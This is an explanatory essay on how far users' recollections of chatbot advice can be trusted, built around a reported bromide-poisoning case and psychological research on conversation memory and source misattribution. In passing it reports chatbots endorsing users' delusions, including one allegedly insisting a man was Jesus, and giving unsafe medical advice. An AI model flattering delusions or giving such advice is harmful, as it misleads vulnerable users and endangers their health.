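# How reliable are users' memories of what an AI assistant told them?

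## What does a report about chatbot advice claim, and where does memory enter it?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), questions they might once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults used a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Some users later say that the advice harmed them. Their evidence is usually an account, meaning a description of the conversation from memory. The chat log, which stores both sides' messages, would show what the chatbot wrote, but often only the user has seen it. Doctors, journalists and courts then have to decide how much to trust the account, and most of the evidence relevant to that decision comes from the psychology of memory.

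### The bromism case

One of the most widely covered reports of this kind is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by three doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk. It describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to a hospital emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He reported taking no medicines or supplements. His physical examination and blood sodium were normal, but his blood chloride reading was far too high. This pattern can arise when the laboratory test registers another substance in the blood as chloride. After ruling out alternatives with poison-control specialists, the doctors concluded that he had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives contained bromide salts, but is now rare. Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to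 escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

The patient explained what he had done only as he improved on fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. He did this "after consultation with ChatGPT", where, the doctors wrote, he had read that "chloride can be swapped with bromide, though likely for other ...".

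The last part of that sentence could have come from ChatGPT, the man or his doctors. ChatGPT may have included the caveat in its answer, and the man may have ignored it. He may have worked out in hospital that the answer had probably concerned cleaning. Or the doctors may have added a guess. Journalists interpreted the sentence differently. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* took it as the doctors' remark about where such a swap would work. Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT's salt-free diet* took it as the doctors' theory that the man had misinterpreted an answer because of how he phrased his question. The word "likely" fits an afterthought better than a caveat in the original answer, but the grammar allows both. The difference matters because on one reading the chatbot gave dangerous dietary advice, and on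 another it gave a defensible answer to a question about chemicals.

The doctors had no access to the chat log. They wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what ChatGPT had told their patient, since each response is unique and builds on what the user typed before. They inferred from the timeline that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The response included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

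Some later accounts have dropped the doctors' caution. *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), in Psychiatric Times, states as fact that AI recommended the substitution. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists writing about a different patient, mention a man who took bromide "at the suggestion of an AI chatbot". But the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, keeps the word "reportedly" in its title for the incident.

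### Five claims in one report

The report "ChatGPT told him to eat bromide" contains at least five claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. *He used the chatbot.* This rests on his word. The doctors' estimate of the version assumes that he used ChatGPT and does nothing to confirm it. His account history could have settled the matter easily.
2. *What he asked.* This also rests on his word, and the doctors do not give his question at all, even in paraphrase. Whether he mentioned food is perhaps the most important missing fact in the case.
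3. *What it answered.* Here there is his memory plus a little outside support. The doctors got an answer with bromide in it, and according to Vice the news site 404 Media also did, with no warning about toxicity. Against that, Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026 and none made the mistake, though by then the models had changed. Such a replay, which means putting the same or a similar question to the model again, bears on what a model can produce and leaves open what it did produce for one man on one day.
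4. *What qualifications it gave.* The only evidence is the half-sentence about cleaning, which may not come from the man's memory at all.
5. *The answer caused the act.* This rests on his memory of his own reasons. In the doctors' telling he had already decided to give up chloride when he consulted ChatGPT, so the most the chatbot can have supplied is the replacement.

The strongest evidence in the case, the man's blood test, doesn't bear on any of the five. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the reference range, which proves he took in a great deal of bromide. It would have been just as high if he had got the idea from a website, a chemistry lesson or a friend. Being right about the bromide makes him somewhat more credible in general, but the test can't confirm the wording of a chatbot answer he had read months earlier.

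A complete, authentic chat log would settle the first four claims but help less with the fifth. It would contradict his story if the chat came after he ordered the bromide. Even if the chat came first, which would fit his story, the log would not show what he would have done without the chatbot.

The published account is also the doctors' summary, in their own words, of what the man told them. He was recovering from psychosis when he spoke to them, and bromism can itself disturb memory and thinking, as Live Science notes. Even a healthy man would have had trouble recalling accurately what the chatbot told him.

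### How memory works

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, when a person takes something in and forms a memory of it; storage, when the memory lasts or fades; and retrieval, when the person brings it back to mind. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* finds the science at odds with the old and natural view that all three are copying, which it calls the "xerox model". The paper traces this view from Plato, who compared memory to a block of wax that takes the impression of a seal, to Hume, who thought that any departure from the original was a defect in the faculty of memory.

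Memories begin to differ from the original at encoding. The review *State-Dependent Memory* reports that people keep very little verbatim. The version they store already has omissions, elaborations and intrusions, often from inferences they do not notice making. A man thinking about his diet when he reads that bromide can replace chloride may store the sentence with "in food" added, though he never saw those words.

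Memories change again when people retrieve them. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people remember drawings and stories. His work and many later studies established that people rebuild meaningful material from stored fragments and fill the gaps with general knowledge and conventional ideas. Healthy memory works this way. Daniel Schacter's list of seven common memory errors has become a standard reference. *Defending the narrative self* recounts his argument that these errors come from a system that keeps what is useful about the past and reshapes it for present needs. So a user whose account differs from the chat log is not necessarily ill or careless.

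For chatbot advice, the most important distinction is between gist memory, for the meaning of what was said, and verbatim memory, for the exact words. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store both at the same time. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* explains it with a farmer who owns 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. Verbatim memory holds those numbers for a short time, while the gist, something like "more cows than dogs", lasts longer. Researchers do not fully agree on how the two fade. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* describes an experiment by Christiaansen in which people remembered a prose passage's main character best, then the paragraph, then the gist of sentences, and the wording least, but all four faded at about the same rate. On either view, the exact wording is what a person is least likely to remember after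 three months.

People may be especially likely to forget small words. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* reports that functional items, the words that serve a grammatical role, are less memorable than others. It interprets this result using fuzzy-trace theory, under which a reader of "The man was bitten by the dog" may remember the event but forget the passive form. The work used sentences in a laboratory, so it doesn't measure how often people misremember chatbot advice. Still, a "not", an "only" or a "may" can make the difference between safe and dangerous advice, and a person can forget any of these words while confidently remembering the topic.

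Two measures keep apart what people often run together when they call a memory "good". Completeness is the share of what was said that a person can recall. Accuracy is the share of what a person recalls that was in fact said. To measure either, researchers such as Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, record a conversation, cut the transcript into "idea units", the smallest pieces that carry a meaning of their own, and compare them with what participants write down later. Suppose a chatbot's answer has 20 such units, and a user recalls 5, of which 4 were really there. Then

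$$\text{completeness} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%.$$

An account can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If ChatGPT wrote that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning products and must not be eaten, a man who recalls only that bromide can replace chloride scores 100% for accuracy on that one unit, but his account is dangerously misleading. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, there is little chance of checking either measure objectively unless someone recorded the conversation.

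Source memory is memory for where a piece of information came from. When it fails, a person can still remember the information but assign it to the wrong source, an error called source misattribution. *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* describes how features of similar events, or of events a person has only imagined, can blend into one recollection that feels real. The man with bromism had been reading about salt from several sources and had bought a chemical from a website. A sincere memory of reading about bromide in ChatGPT's answer would feel much the same to him whether he had read it there or on the seller's page, though nothing in the case suggests that he confused his sources.

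### Four ways an account can be wrong

A user's account of a chatbot's advice can be wrong because the user misread the answer, forgot part of it, came to remember it differently, or is lying. People who argue over a report tend to argue about whether the user is lying, but the other three can happen to a completely honest user.

Users can misread a chatbot's advice before they have had time to forget it, and there is good evidence that this, or something close to it, is common. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home, and assigned three of four groups to consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Yet when participants listed the relevant conditions straight afterwards, fewer than 34.5% of responses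 included one. Forgetting can explain little of this gap, because it appeared within minutes. Misreading may not explain all of it either, because participants were asked to name the conditions behind their decision, and some may have read a correct suggestion and rejected it. Only about a third of the conditions the chatbots named were correct, so participants had reason to be selective.

Forgetting removes details from a user's account. *Attention and working memory* groups Schacter's memory errors and counts poor attention at the time as a form of forgetting. For judging an account, poor attention is better grouped with misreading. An interview the same evening will not recover a warning the user skimmed past, though it does help with details that he took in and would have lost by the following month.

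Distortion changes a memory or adds to it. It includes source misattribution, suggestion and bias. Suggestion occurs when details from a leading question or a later news story become part of the memory, and bias when the memory shifts to fit the person's beliefs or interests. A distorted account can be fuller and more vivid than an accurate one, so detail is a poor guide to accuracy.

Lying involves no fault of memory. The person knows what the chatbot wrote and says something else.

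A misunderstood question, a failure of memory and deliberate concealment can look the same from the outside. The man with bromism first told the hospital that he took no supplements. The blood test exposed the omission but not the reason for it. He may have thought of sodium bromide as a kind of salt, which the question did not seem to cover. The poisoning may have clouded his memory. Or he may have hidden it, since he was by then suspicious even of the water the staff offered him.

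### What is unusual about conversations with chatbots

If a patient says a printed leaflet told her to double a dose, anyone can check the leaflet. Chatbot advice is harder to check because there is no single fixed text, and similar questions can get different answers. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. If both had later described their advice correctly, their reports would have seemed to contradict each other.

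Some of the variation depends on what the user typed earlier. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model, and found that a non-negligible share drew different kinds of answer in different conversations. Answers were generally less consistent when a conversation had stayed on one topic. Some of the variation also depends on what an assistant has stored about the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers let assistants write notes after a harmless chat, such as one about organising a garage, and then asked an unrelated question whose answer needed certain facts. With Google's Gemini, the chat and its notes raised the rate of missing information from 16% to 27%. A user may therefore be right that an answer lacked a warning, even if a sceptic who asks the same question gets one.

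Identical anonymous requests can produce different answers. *Ask Again* (2026), which tested three AI web interfaces in July 2026, could not determine whether the differences came from the model, the search results it used, or experiments the providers were running. Users also may not know which version of a product answered them. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's Health mode was selected by hand for 50 medical questions but activated for only 42.

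Chatbot advice also normally has no witness, since it goes to one person, who may be the only one ever to read it. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) contrasts this with online forums, where other members can publicly challenge and correct advice.

Unlike most spoken conversations, a chat often leaves a full written record, which can greatly change what a case report can establish. Pierre and colleagues treated a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT, and they reviewed her chat logs. They could therefore quote the chatbot's assurance that "You're not crazy" and also report its warning that it could never replace her real brother. In the bromism case, nobody can now determine whether the chatbot gave any warnings.

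But people who describe what a chatbot told them may not have checked the record first. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026 over exchanges that he says drove him into a religious mania and nearly to his death. He needed six months before he was ready to review his own logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). Old conversations can also be hard to navigate. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) reports that all ten data workers who went back to old AI conversations had to work out again what was in them and how they were organised, especially after a week or more. Other users have no record to check because they deleted the conversation or held it in a temporary mode.

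## How much of a conversation do people remember, and how much of that is right?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared what people recall of spoken conversations with recordings of them. In most of these experiments, people leave out most of the conversation, but most of what they recall is right. People omit things in every study, while their accuracy depends a good deal on how researchers score it and on what else the participants had been reading.

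### Recall after twenty minutes

Brown-Schmidt and colleagues seated young adults in groups of three, about four feet apart. Two of them talked for five minutes while the third played computer chess within earshot, and they rotated until every pair had talked. The suggested topics were favourite music, television shows and living in Nashville. Everyone then watched a 20-minute film about astrophysics and learned only afterwards that there was a memory test. They had ten minutes per conversation to write down all they could remember, word for word, including who said what.

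Twenty groups produced 60 conversations, which averaged about 1,000 words and 221 idea units. Speakers recalled 30% of the units they had spoken. The people they were talking to recalled 23%, and overhearers recalled 12%. Nobody recalled more than 44% of a conversation they had taken part in, and 59% of the units were recalled by neither partner.

Participants wrote down 11,114 idea units in all. Of these, 9,012 matched something in the recording and 461 were wrong. The rest, about 15%, were commentary, such as a private thought or an inference from what the other person had said. Leaving the commentary out,

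$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{9012}{9012 + 461} \approx 95\%.$$

Participants also named the right speaker for about 96% of the units they recalled from their own conversations. This was fairly easy because each conversation had only two speakers. A chatbot user may have to remember whether something came from the chatbot, one of several websites or a friend. Research on memory for AI output addresses this harder problem.

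The scoring was lenient, as coders counted a unit as recalled if its meaning survived, whatever the words. They gave full credit to a participant who had said "Oh damn" on hearing about a hockey game and later wrote "Oh that's dope". This leniency is reasonable for small talk, but with advice it could hide the error that matters. A coder might well accept "you can use bromide instead of chloride" as the gist of "bromide can sometimes stand in for chloride", though only the first sounds like a recommendation. The 95% therefore measures accuracy of meaning, loosely judged, and accuracy for exact wording would be lower.

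Leaving out commentary also makes recall look more accurate. One participant correctly recalled that her partner had mentioned a local restaurant. She then wrote that she "immediately jumped at that", which the coders set aside as commentary, and that she had heard a lot about the place, which they marked wrong because she had never said so. If a user reported that a chatbot "was basically telling me it was safe", an experiment would also set that aside as commentary, but a doctor or a lawyer could easily take it for a quotation. When two of the coders scored the same recalls independently, their agreement on accuracy, corrected for chance, was only moderate, and most disagreements were over whether a unit was a true recollection or an extrapolation.

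### Recall after days and weeks

People usually complain about a chatbot more than twenty minutes after talking to it. *MEMCONS* (2023), an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, tested memory after a week. According to Somers, in *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*, 21 pairs of people talked, and one member of each pair wrote notes straight afterwards. A week later, both partners recalled the conversation aloud. Only 4.7% of its details were recalled accurately by both, so two honest people describing the same conversation will mostly describe different parts of it.

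The notes contained 24% of the idea units and were 91% accurate. Taking notes increased how much people remembered after a week, with note-takers recalling 18% of the conversation and their partners 13%, but the two groups were equally accurate. Note-takers recalled 46% of the units in their notes and 9% of the units they hadn't written down. Some of that gap must arise because people write down what they already remember best, but it is still a reason to ask whether a user made notes at the time.

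Several experiments have compared how well people remember their own words with how well they remember their partner's. The figures here come from Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, who report their own results alongside those of three earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Delay | Own words recalled | Partner's words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benoit and Benoit (1988) | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues (2024) | 20 minutes | 30% | 23% |
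| Ross and Sicoly (1979) | 3 to 4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| *MEMCONS* (2023) | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |

Ross and Sicoly's participants recalled far less after a few days than the *MEMCONS* participants did after a week, so the differences between rows reflect topic and procedure at least as much as delay. Comparing delays within a single study is a better guide to forgetting. *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999) cites a study by Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey in which people recalled about 10% of a conversation immediately and 4% a month later.

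Benoit and Benoit found no memory advantage for one's own words, and neither did two studies by Stafford and her colleagues. One proposed explanation is that in routine get-acquainted talk people consider some of their own remarks too trivial to report. Some evidence also suggests that people remember answers better than questions, which matters for chatbot users because the question often determines whether the answer was reasonable. *In Conversation, Answers Are Remembered Better Than the Questions Themselves* reports that people heard questions and answers about pictures, and a day later they recognised the names of pictures that had served as answers more accurately than those that had appeared in questions. This may be partly an effect of order. A dissertation, *The Nature of Memory for Conversations*, describes similar games in which people best recognised whatever came second in a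 pair, whether or not it answered a question. Both sets of experiments tested recognition of single names, which is very different from recalling a prompt.

Delay seems to reduce the completeness of people's accounts much more than their accuracy. In their review *How We Remember Conversation*, Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) conclude that people compensate for forgetting by leaving out what they no longer trust, so later accounts contain less than early ones but are about as accurate. If that holds for chatbot advice, what users report after three months is nearly as trustworthy as what they report after three days.

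An experiment by Ross and Sicoly, described in the same review, should lower confidence in the 95% figure. Only 56% of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors were attributing to the partner things that people had read before the conversation or inferred themselves. Another experiment, by Miller and colleagues, found an error rate of 7%, so 56% accuracy is not typical. But 56% may be the more relevant figure for users who look up a health problem before asking a chatbot about it, because Ross and Sicoly's participants also read before they talked. The Nashville conversations involved no such reading.

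### John Dean and the Watergate tapes

These experiments used conversations in which nobody had much at stake, and people might remember an important conversation better. The best-known test of that idea was unplanned. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, testified to a Senate committee about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, carried out at Democratic Party offices for Nixon's re-election campaign. He described dozens of meetings from memory, using newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing and when. His testimony was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in his office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings.

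Dean testified that at a meeting on 15 September 1972, nine months earlier, Nixon had asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and been pleased that the indictments stopped at a minor figure, Gordon Liddy. Dean also remembered warning Nixon that the matter might one day unravel. Neisser found that hardly a word of this was true. Nixon said none of those things at the start of the meeting, where Dean placed them. He did praise Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not recall it. Dean had actually assured Nixon that nothing would "come crashing down". Neisser scored Dean's account of the opening at close to zero even for gist. He thought Dean remembered the meeting as he would have liked it to go, but was trying to tell the truth, since the real conversation was just as incriminating as the one he described.

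Dean did better on the meeting of 21 March 1973. He spent most of an hour delivering a report he had prepared on the cover-up, and he later gave the gist of that hour accurately. But he forgot almost all of the next 45 minutes, after Nixon's chief of staff, Haldeman, had joined them. He remembered Nixon's remarks that a million dollars in blackmail money could be found, but placed them in a meeting on 13 March. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to make the remark that day, but the transcript for 13 March contains nothing like it.

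Yet Dean was right about the most important facts. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew of it, and the men Dean accused went to prison. Neisser thought Dean had picked up what many conversations had in common and then recalled it as though it had happened in one. Neisser called such memories "repisodic". Nixon made the million-dollar remark repeatedly on 21 March, and Dean had rehearsed his own report before he gave it and probably many times since.

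Dean's case therefore supports some chatbot users' memories more than others'. Someone who spent weeks with a chatbot that kept endorsing a delusion has a repeated experience to draw on, and could get every quoted exchange wrong and still be right about the pattern. A man who asked once what could replace chloride has only that answer to remember, and if he gets its gist wrong, his account may not be right about anything broader. Dean was also only one witness, an ambitious man who Neisser guessed reconstructed more than most people would.

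### What patients remember of medical advice

A medical consultation is more like asking a chatbot for advice than a chat about television is, because one person wants help, the other gives instructions, and forgetting an instruction can do harm. In *Factors associated with patient recall of key information in ambulatory specialty care*, Laws, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded 189 visits by 101 patients to heart and kidney clinics. A researcher phoned each patient about a week later, asked them to recall everything important from the visit, and then prompted them about anything they had left out.

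Patients recalled 49% of the decisions and recommendations accurately without help and another 36% with a prompt. They got the remaining 15% wrong or could not recall them. These recall rates are far higher than the roughly 13% in the *MEMCONS* experiment, largely because the researchers counted larger pieces of conversation. A clinic visit contained about seven decisions or recommendations, and each may have taken many sentences to settle. When researchers count smaller pieces, patients recall about as little as other people do. For *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, Siegrist, Mata and colleagues (2021) recorded doctors discharging patients from a Basel emergency department. Immediately afterwards, without prompts, patients recalled about 28% of the doctors' utterances.

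The clinic patients failed to recall 51% of the items accurately without prompting. They recalled about 10% of all items wrongly or partly wrongly, so even if every error came up unprompted, they left out about four items for each one they got wrong. Patients without a high-school diploma accurately recalled 38% of items without prompting, while college graduates recalled 65%, so an average can be a poor guide to any one person.

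Patients are less likely to remember everything a doctor tells them when the doctor tells them more. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites a 1966 result from Ley, in which 81.8% of patients who had received two statements from a doctor could recall both, but only 3.0% of those who had received seven or more could recall them all. Some of this drop is expected, because a longer list gives patients more chances to miss something. But if each statement had been as likely to be recalled as in a list of two, about half of the patients with seven would have recalled them all ($0.818^{7/2} \approx 0.49$). So extra statements seem to have made each one harder to remember.

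Popular claims can overstate how much patients forget, though. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* did not support the common claim that people immediately forget 40% to 80% of what medical staff tell them. Its patients each had a single health problem, and the researchers checked their recall against the doctor's notes, which are a weaker standard than a recording because the doctor may not have noted everything. Even in this study, a doctor who gave four instructions could be almost certain that the patient would forget one or two.

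### How chatbot advice differs

A chatbot user is like the addressee in these experiments, and usually gets answers much longer than the question. Some features of chatbot advice should make it easier to remember than speech. Users can read at their own pace and reread sentences, and they chose the question, often because the answer mattered to them. Anyone who acts on the advice or returns to it every day also rehearses it, as Dean rehearsed his report. Headings may help too. Siegrist and colleagues trained some doctors to announce a table of contents and then speak under "chapter headings", and their patients recalled more than patients of doctors trained in empathy. Chatbot answers with headings have the same structure, although headings may also make it easier to skip parts.

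Other features should make memory worse. A long answer with a dozen suggestions is the kind of list that Ley's patients had trouble remembering. At the clinics, patients recalled less when the doctor did more of the talking, and in many chats the chatbot writes nearly all the text. Some users skim, and inattention has lasting effects on memory. In *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events*, 128 pairs of friends talked by video about something bad that had happened to one of them. About four weeks later, the attentive listeners recalled more than those the researchers had distracted.

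A saved chat may also give users less reason to remember. In *Intentional forgetting*, Eskritt and Ma (2013) had people play the card-matching game Concentration. Half of them could first note down where the cards were, and these players remembered less, apparently because they expected to consult their notes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Taking Notes May Impede Your Ability to Remember Stuff*. The apparently opposite *MEMCONS* result came from a different kind of note-taking. Its participants had to remember the conversation to write about it, which is itself practice, while the card players could copy what was in front of them. A chat history is closer to the card players' notes because the software stores it without any effort from the user. Someone who relied on having that record and then lost it may be worse off than someone who never had one.

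Nobody appears to have measured how much chatbot advice people can freely recall after several months. Bean and colleagues tested people straight after the chat. Experiments on spoken conversation allow only a rough guess. If a chatbot's answer contained 20 idea units, a user would remember two or three after a week at the *MEMCONS* rate for a partner's words, and about one after a month at the rate Stafford and her colleagues found. The user would probably remember the direct answer to their question and forget most of the rest.

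### When the missing part is a warning

If omission is the commonest failure, a user who does not mention a warning may simply have forgotten it. A short calculation gives an idea of how little this silence proves. Let $q$ be the chance that a user who read a warning mentions it when giving an account, and suppose that users who read no warning never report one. An account without a warning then favours "there was none" over "there was one" by a factor of

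$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

At the addressees' rate of 23%, the factor is 1.3, so someone who initially thought a warning and no warning equally likely should raise their probability of no warning from 50% to only 56%. At the 49% that clinic patients recalled without help, the factor is about 2 and the result is 66%. If a direct question raised $q$ to the 85% that patients reached with prompts, a firm denial would be much stronger evidence, with a factor of nearly 7 and a result of 87%. But the clinic researchers prompted patients about things that had actually come up. A user asked about a warning that never existed might come to "remember" it, and the calculation assumes that this doesn't happen.

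The true value of $q$ for chatbot warnings is unknown. Users may remember a warning along with the advice it directly follows. Evans, Polyn and colleagues (2025), in *The organization of memory for conversation*, found that people tend to recall neighbouring ideas together, in roughly their original order. But many warnings are short and routine. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found that people recalled longer idea units more often than shorter ones, and the 2018 review reports that people remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than mundane content. A suggestion to eat bromide should therefore be easier to remember than "consult a professional first". If so, users will tend to remember the alarming part of an answer and forget the part that made it safer, and their accounts will make chatbots look more reckless than they were. A study cited in the review of older medical work hints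 at the same pattern. Only 14% of patients leaving hospital knew the side effects of their new drugs, though some of the others may never have been told.

Users can also forget how hard they pressed for an answer. Bruck and colleagues asked 24 mothers to question their four-year-olds about a play session, then tested the mothers' memory of the conversation about three days later. The mothers remembered its meaning better than its wording, and they had trouble recalling whether the child had volunteered a statement or made it after prompting. Warning the mothers about the memory test did not help. Questioning a small child takes more effort than typing to a chatbot, so users may do better. But a user who says "it told me to stop taking my tablets" could be reporting the chatbot's words accurately and still leave out that they had asked five times for permission to stop.

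## Do people remember whether the AI said it?

A user who remembers advice correctly can still credit it to the wrong source. People rarely make this mistake about spoken conversation, and the young adults who chatted in Nashville named the right speaker about 96% of the time. People have done much worse in experiments with AI-written text, in one case no better than chance.

### How people work out where a memory came from

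Most research on this question uses the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. According to the framework, memories don't usually include a record of their source, so people have to infer it. An encyclopedia entry of the same name, by Johnson and Mitchell, explains how they do this. People store some features of an event, such as what they saw, where they were, how they felt and what they were thinking. When they later recall some of those features, they compare them with what they expect a memory from each possible source to be like. Memories of things people saw tend to have more visual detail, while memories of things they imagined tend to include more of the mental effort of imagining them. So a user who can picture a sentence halfway down a ChatGPT answer will probably conclude that ChatGPT wrote it, while one who remembers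 working an idea out will probably conclude that it was their own.

People usually make these judgements quickly and without deliberation. They can also check a memory against other facts, which takes longer, and they are more likely to do this when a mistake would have serious consequences. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, which can't be right if Frank was out of town that night. A chatbot user could similarly check whether they had opened an account by the date they remember.

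When a memory fits several sources equally well, people guess, and they tend to choose whatever seems familiar or plausible. False memories have less perceptual detail than true ones on average, but right and wrong attributions come from the same mental process, so people can't reliably tell which are right by how the memories feel. People can also remember their own inferences as something a source told them. In experiments from the 1970s, people who heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remembered hearing that he broke it. In the same way, a user who reads that bromide behaves chemically much like chloride could remember reading that one can replace the other.

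People generally find it harder to remember where information came from than to remember the information. Huang and Shanks (2021) note in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* that poor attention harms memory for the source more than it harms recognition, and that people make more mistakes when sources are similar. A user who skimmed several web pages and a chatbot's answer in one evening may therefore recognise a claim easily but have little idea which of them it came from.

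### Ideas developed with a chatbot

The most direct test with a chatbot is *The AI Memory Gap*, by Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026). They gave 184 adults in the US and UK eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. Participants produced five ideas of one to three words for each problem, then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence. A chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini was available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone worked in all four combinations of ideas and sentences with and without AI. Participants had to type their own text when the chatbot was unavailable, and could only paste in its text and delete parts of it when it was available.

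About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the short ideas behind them, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether they had come up with the underlying idea on their own or "with AI support", then did the same for the sentence itself. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of the first. The figures below are the researchers' statistical estimates for ideas, and the last column is calculated from the one before it.

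| Source of the idea | Writer of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Credited the idea to work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 92% | 8% |
| AI | User | 38% | 38% |
| User | AI | 64% | 36% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79% |

In the second row, participants credited the AI with 38% of its ideas and claimed the other 62% as their own. Guessing would have been right half the time, so something was biasing them towards the wrong answer, probably who had written the sentence. They tended to think an idea was theirs when they had written the sentence themselves, and they gave the chatbot more credit when it had written the sentence. They still remembered something about whose idea it was, because among sentences they had written, they credited the AI with 38% of its ideas and only 8% of their own, a gap of 30 percentage points. Among sentences the chatbot had written, the gap was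 43 points.

Participants were better at identifying who had written the sentence, getting 79% to 92% correct. This is unsurprising, since they could see the sentence and many said they had looked for clues in its style. Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. It estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI.

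These mistakes would distort reports of harm in two ways. Users who remember a chatbot's idea as their own may not report the incident. For example, someone who turns a chatbot's suggestion into a detailed plan and gets hurt may blame only themselves and never mention the chatbot. Users can also remember their own idea as the chatbot's and report an incident that did not happen, or at least not in that form. Suppose a woman proposes stopping her medication and the chatbot replies with a fluent paragraph on how to do it. She may later remember that the chatbot suggested stopping. The paragraph might still be dangerous, but her report would be wrong about who raised the idea.

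The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often users are right when they credit an idea to the AI. If each row of the table had the same number of ideas, about 73% of the ideas that participants credited to AI would have come from it, and the rest would have been their own. The figure would change with the mix of tasks. It also depends on a loosely worded question, so some of the errors are probably disagreements about credit. A participant whose own idea the chatbot had written up might reasonably say that the idea came about "with AI support", and one who had steered the chatbot towards a particular idea might reasonably claim it as their own.

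Participants didn't realise how often they were wrong. When the AI had supplied an idea and they had written it up themselves, they were right 38% of the time, but their average confidence was 80 out of 100. Their confidence was only slightly higher, at 85, when they had done everything themselves. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, relative to their actual scores.

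Participants said they had worked on 27% of the sentences they had never seen. The rate was 18% for problems that were new to them and 39% for problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had made the unseen sentences on those problems distinctive. One of these unseen sentences was a proposal to clean the sea with "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp". A few participants said they took brand names or highly technical terms as signs of AI help. People who reason this way could easily credit a chatbot with a strange suggestion that no chatbot ever made.

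### Recalling ideas without a list

A user describing a conversation from memory usually has no list of sentences to sort. Experiments on unconscious plagiarism come closer to this situation because participants have to produce the ideas themselves. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students take turns suggesting new uses for objects such as a brick. The students then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and left the rest alone. A week later, they tried to list the ideas that had originally been theirs, with instructions not to guess.

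On average, students wrongly listed as their own 0.26 of the other students' ideas that they had left alone and about 1.4 of the ones they had improved. In a second experiment, about student life, the averages were 0.62 and 1.59. Imagining an idea did not reliably increase the error. Perfect and Stark argue that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, so people later mistake one for the other. This may be why Zindulka's participants claimed so many AI ideas as their own after writing the sentences themselves.

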